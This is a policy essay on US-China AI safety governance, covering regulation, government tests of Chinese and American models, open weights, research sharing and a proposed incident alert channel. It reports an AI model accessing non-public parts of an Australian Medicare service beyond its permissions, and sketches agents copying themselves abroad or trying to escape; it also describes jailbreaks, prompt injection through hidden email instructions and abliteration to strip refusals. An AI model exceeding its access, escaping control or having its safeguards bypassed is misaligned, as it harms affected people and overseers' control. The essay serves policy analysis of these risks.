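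China relies mainly on guidance for the larger dangers. In September 2025 its cybersecurity standards committee published a voluntary framework that names loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks developers should manage. China's 2025 national emergency plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as Karson and Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) found that the country had done little to prepare for a catastrophe that begins during research and development. The paper suggests that Chinese developers adopt frontier safety policies, in which a company commits to precautions in advance.

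China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It represents Chinese safety research abroad and gives foreign scientists a point of contact, but it has no power to inspect companies or stop them from releasing models.

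### What American companies must do

Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to test frontier models before release. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, a June 2026 executive order set up a framework for companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. Executive orders direct federal agencies and can bind companies only where an existing law gives the president that power.

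The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, is responsible for the testing. It now publishes under the name CAISSI, to match the government's new term for AI. It has agreements with the main American laboratories to test their models before release, but it can't block a release. Some of its methods are unfinished. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

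The US government's most forceful intervention so far used export law. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. MacCarthy and Schonander report that three days later the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both models, and the company withdrew Fable for all users. By mid-July the government had lifted the restriction on Fable but still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users. Export law lets the government decide which foreigners may use a model, but it doesn't require the developer to make the model safer for Americans.

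State law goes further. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report rather than 15 days.

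California's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Zhipu's revenue was $105 million in 2025, so those duties would not cover it even if California could enforce its law in Beijing.

Much of the rest depends on companies' own promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu, each promised to set their own limit for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that limit. California can fine a company that breaks its published plan, but the company may rewrite the plan as long as it explains why.

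| Danger | Binding rules in China | Binding rules in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden or offensive content | Tests and registration before public release | Few, because the Constitution protects most speech |
| Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | No specific test | California: large developers must follow their own published plan |
| Loss of control before release | Outside the chatbot rules | California: large developers must report on internal risks |
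| Publishing the weights of a dangerous model | No specific limit | No specific limit |

### How well the models' safeguards work

In September 2025 CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. People still quote these figures, but newer models have since replaced the ones tested from both countries.

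Newer results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested Zhipu's model on 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, first asked directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The results aren't directly comparable with the DeepSeek test, which used different requests on another company's model, but a leading Chinese model now resists some well-known jailbreaks.

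The model did much worse when the request didn't sound criminal. In ten tasks, CAISI gave it a flawed version of the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser and asked it to write a program exploiting the flaw, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

The test design favoured the American models in one way. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters Zhipu may add to its online service, while the American models had their companies' filters switched on. The comparison is fair for judging the danger from criminals, who can download the weights too, but it shows less about how careful Zhipu is with its own customers. CAISI also reported a result in Zhipu's favour, although a US government agency might be expected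 to find fault with Chinese models. None of 31 public methods for hijacking an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email it reads, worked on GLM-5.2.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a stronger model with equally weak cyber safeguards. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that nothing in the model stopped it from attempting attacks. A simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines took 32 steps, roughly 20 hours' work for a human expert. Over ten attempts, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best American models averaged 28.5. The network had no defenders, so a well-guarded company would be harder for K3 to attack.

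The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so this exercise compares the models' skill, not their safeguards. Taken with the GLM-5.2 results, it suggests that the best Chinese models are less capable of causing harm than the best American ones but more likely to comply with harmful requests. Which is more dangerous depends on the user, since a patient gang may get further with a weaker model that never refuses than with a stronger one that does.

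### Where self-interest is enough

Governments take most care over harms that would fall on them. Beijing worries about what its citizens read, and its rules have visibly changed Chinese models. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Training data may explain part of the difference, since much Chinese text online is already censored. But the pattern also fits what one would expect if companies were careful mainly about the outputs their own government monitors.

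The same motive could lead a government to guard against catastrophic dangers once it believed in them. Testing whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens costs little compared with an epidemic, so China's binding rules more likely lack such a test because the government has been slow to recognize the danger than because of a conflict of interest. Foreign evidence could help it recognize the danger. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese regulators would probably respond better to proposals about criminals and terrorists than to ones about loss of control.

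Countries have less incentive to prevent harm that falls mostly abroad, as it could with an unsafe open-weight model that people download worldwide. The risk of lawsuits and lost customers gives international companies some reason to be careful, but a small developer with few foreign customers has less to lose.

Precautions that slow development are harder still. Anthropic waited nine weeks between announcing Mythos and releasing a safeguarded version to the public. Zhipu waited two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. No foreign government had to promise anything in return. But both companies delayed only a release, which costs revenue, and could continue their research in the meantime. Halting research for nine weeks would use up about a third of a six-month lead.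 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after the summer's incidents, but only briefly.

Separate national action has worked best for tests, filters and short release delays. Neither the US nor China has unilaterally required a long halt in training, and the competition between them gives each a reason not to.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a model's weights are published, other people may be able to remove its safeguards, even if the developer was careful. Researchers have found that a model's tendency to refuse requests shows up as a fairly simple pattern in its internal activity. Someone who has the weights can find that pattern and cancel it, a technique called abliteration. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards in place and treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

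Tests by a rival government also tend to come too late. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on June 16, but CAISI (2026) finished testing it on July 8 and published the results on July 17. The British and American testers published their K3 results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, but they had no power to stop the release.

The best national response to cyber risk is to repair software before the dangerous models arrive. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, so criminals may be able to use a free model next year to find the flaws Mythos can find today. Anthropic has given about 150 organisations in 15 countries early access to Mythos so they can fix flaws first. None of them is Chinese, and Dario Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. But when these organisations repair widely used software, Chinese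 hospitals that install the update benefit too. Parallel action is most effective in cases like this, where protecting America also helps China without an agreement.

Nobody can repair the human body in the same way. Vaccines and better ventilation help, but a few months' warning before free models give good advice on pathogens is too little to prepare a population. The most promising precaution is for developers to leave the most dangerous biological material out of the training data. Abliteration can make a model willing to answer, but it can't supply knowledge the model never had. A determined group with the data and expertise could still train the missing knowledge into the model.

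If American developers filter their data and one Chinese developer doesn't, anyone can still download the Chinese model, and the reverse is also true. MacCarthy and Schonander warn Washington against using the talks to push China away from open weights, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. They suggest joint technical work on making open models safer. Their advice is sensible as long as such work can keep up with what the models can do, but if a model could help cause a pandemic, the only options would be to publish its weights or withhold them. Both governments have a strong interest in withholding them, so they might reach a narrow agreement on such models even if they can't agree to slow down.

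### Safety research that rivals can share

Sharing research could help a rival as well as protect the public. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, separate four ways in which it could go wrong:

- The work might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It might help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
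- It might reveal other national secrets. To study how AI could attack a power grid, for example, researchers may have to describe the grid's weaknesses.
- It might give the rival a chance to do damage, such as by hiding a back door in jointly written software.

They then judge four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Easier to share | They confirm a claim the other side has already made, such as how much compute a training run used |
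| Shared protocols | Easier | They mostly write down what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | Harder | General-purpose tools and computers can also serve capability research, and a partner could tamper with them |
| Evaluation methods | Harder | Drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities can show a rival how to improve its own |

Evaluation is on the harder half of the list because testers have to get a model to do its best, and developers can use the same methods to improve their products. For example, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers later built that instruction into products. A hostile laboratory could also use a demanding test of cyberattacks as a target when training its own models.

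The ranking is rough, and each area has exceptions. Rivals can safely share tests for false or biased answers, general software for running tests, and research on whether tests are reliable. Verification has its own hazards, since an inspector might learn how a data centre protects itself, and a partner might design a measuring device that it could later fool. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws.

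They say they studied only the risks of sharing, not the benefits, so the least risky research to share may not be the most valuable. A better test of an AI model's pathogen skills could be worth sharing despite some risk if the other country lacks one. Sharing only general methods, as Sheehan suggests, would reduce that risk.

Bessent expected the SI Dialogue to share testing methods, which is one of the harder areas. A common definition of an AI incident falls under protocols, one of the easier areas, and reveals almost nothing about how to build a model. The two governments still haven't published one, which suggests that the obstacle is attention or politics more than secrecy.

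Verification tools are also easier to share, though they would be most useful for a shared slowdown. A government that favours parallel tracks today could therefore help build them with little risk to its lead, and decide later whether to use them.

### An incident alert, step by step

In June 2026 an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes reported that this happened during internal training and evaluation, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

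Australia is one of America's closest allies. Suppose the model had instead entered a health insurance database in Hunan. The new incident channel would work only if someone recognised the event as an incident, reported it to Washington and passed it to the right people in Beijing, who then acted on it effectively.

**What triggers an alert.** The most precise official definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026. It defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits, and a near-miss as an event that came close. Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, propose a different test for the channel. They would count malfunctions, theft and misuse,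 but only if the event endangered life or property and required an urgent, large-scale response.

| Event | Control incident under the October guidance? | Incident for Karson and Koh? |
|---|---|---|
| A model enters a closed health database and takes nothing | Yes | Probably not |
| An agent copies itself onto servers in several countries | Yes | Yes, if the danger is urgent and widespread |
| A gang uses a downloaded model to shut down hospitals | No, because the gang gave the instructions | Yes |
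| An agent tries to escape and the safeguards hold | No, a near-miss | No |

The two definitions classify the Hunan case and the gang differently. Neither is wrong, since the first is meant to help companies manage their own agents and the second to prevent an international crisis. The channel probably needs an urgent category and a routine one. Small cases such as the Medicare breach could go into the routine category, giving officials the regular practice that Karson and Koh recommend.

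OpenAI would be the first to know about the incident, if it noticed. Nobody was hurt, so California's law would probably not require a report. The October guidance covers notifying the people affected, the government and the public, but all ten of its practices are voluntary (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). A government channel can't pass on an incident that a company hasn't disclosed.

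Karson and Koh propose that, once the government knows, the State Department send the alert with technical help from CAISI. The State Department already runs the US side of a similar line for nuclear risks, and CAISI knows the laboratories. But in practice the Treasury leads the dialogue.

Karson and Koh suggest that the Chinese foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration answer calls jointly, because the ministry has diplomats and the regulator has technical staff. They prefer civilian offices because military channels are often the first to be disrupted by political disputes. Existing lines would be a poor substitute. Calls on the defence telephone link require 48 hours' notice, and Beijing did not answer the presidential hotline after the US bombed its Belgrade embassy in 1999 or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

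The Chinese officials would first confirm that they had received the message, then find the affected machines. To do this, they would need the times of the intrusion, the network addresses it came from and any stolen passwords it used, but not an explanation of how the model worked. They could then close the way in, save the records and check whether the agent had reached anything else. If the agent was still active after OpenAI believed it had shut everything down, the Chinese officials, not OpenAI, would see it, so their reply could be as valuable to Washington as the alert was to Beijing.

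They would also have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an intelligence agency caught inside a Chinese network could use the channel to blame a runaway model. Karson and Koh would keep clearly hostile acts by governments out of the channel, but in the first hours nobody may know whether an act was hostile. Each side has a good selfish reason to report quickly, since an alert sent before the victim has noticed anything is more believable than an explanation offered afterwards.

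The closest precedents are maritime. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave their navies agreed signals and a yearly meeting to review what had gone wrong. Graylin and colleagues cite it as a model because both sides expected to remain adversaries. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, instead use the maritime safety talks that the American and Chinese militaries have held since 1998. They conclude that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Even so, China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and did not resume them until April 2024.

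### No single agency in charge

Neither country has one body that can test a frontier model, order its developer to fix it and speak for the government abroad. If CAISI found an American model too dangerous to release, it would have to persuade the company or another part of the government to act. The Commerce Department could restrict exports, California could fine a developer that had ignored its own plan, and the NSA and CISA could offer security advice. They might all act, or each might assume another would handle the case. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

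China's Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, which CAISI cannot do. But the Chinese agency's expertise is in content, and other ministries are responsible for industry, science, policing and state security. The foreign ministry handles AI diplomacy, while the commerce ministry announced the September session with the Americans. The Association that foreign scientists meet has no authority over any of these bodies.

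Mismatched delegations have already damaged one set of talks. In MacCarthy and Schonander's account of the 2024 Geneva meeting, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted to trade and politics. A hotline for AI incidents could fail in the same way if an engineer with server logs reached a diplomat who didn't know who should receive them.

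A single powerful agency would have its own problems. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because it was both promoting nuclear power and judging its safety. An AI agency told to win the race and also prevent accidents would face the same conflict. Each country more urgently needs one office that developers must tell about any serious incident, with the authority to suspend the activity that caused it. Either government could create that office without the other's consent. Until Washington does, the American official on the line to Beijing could learn of an accident in the United States from the Chinese side first.
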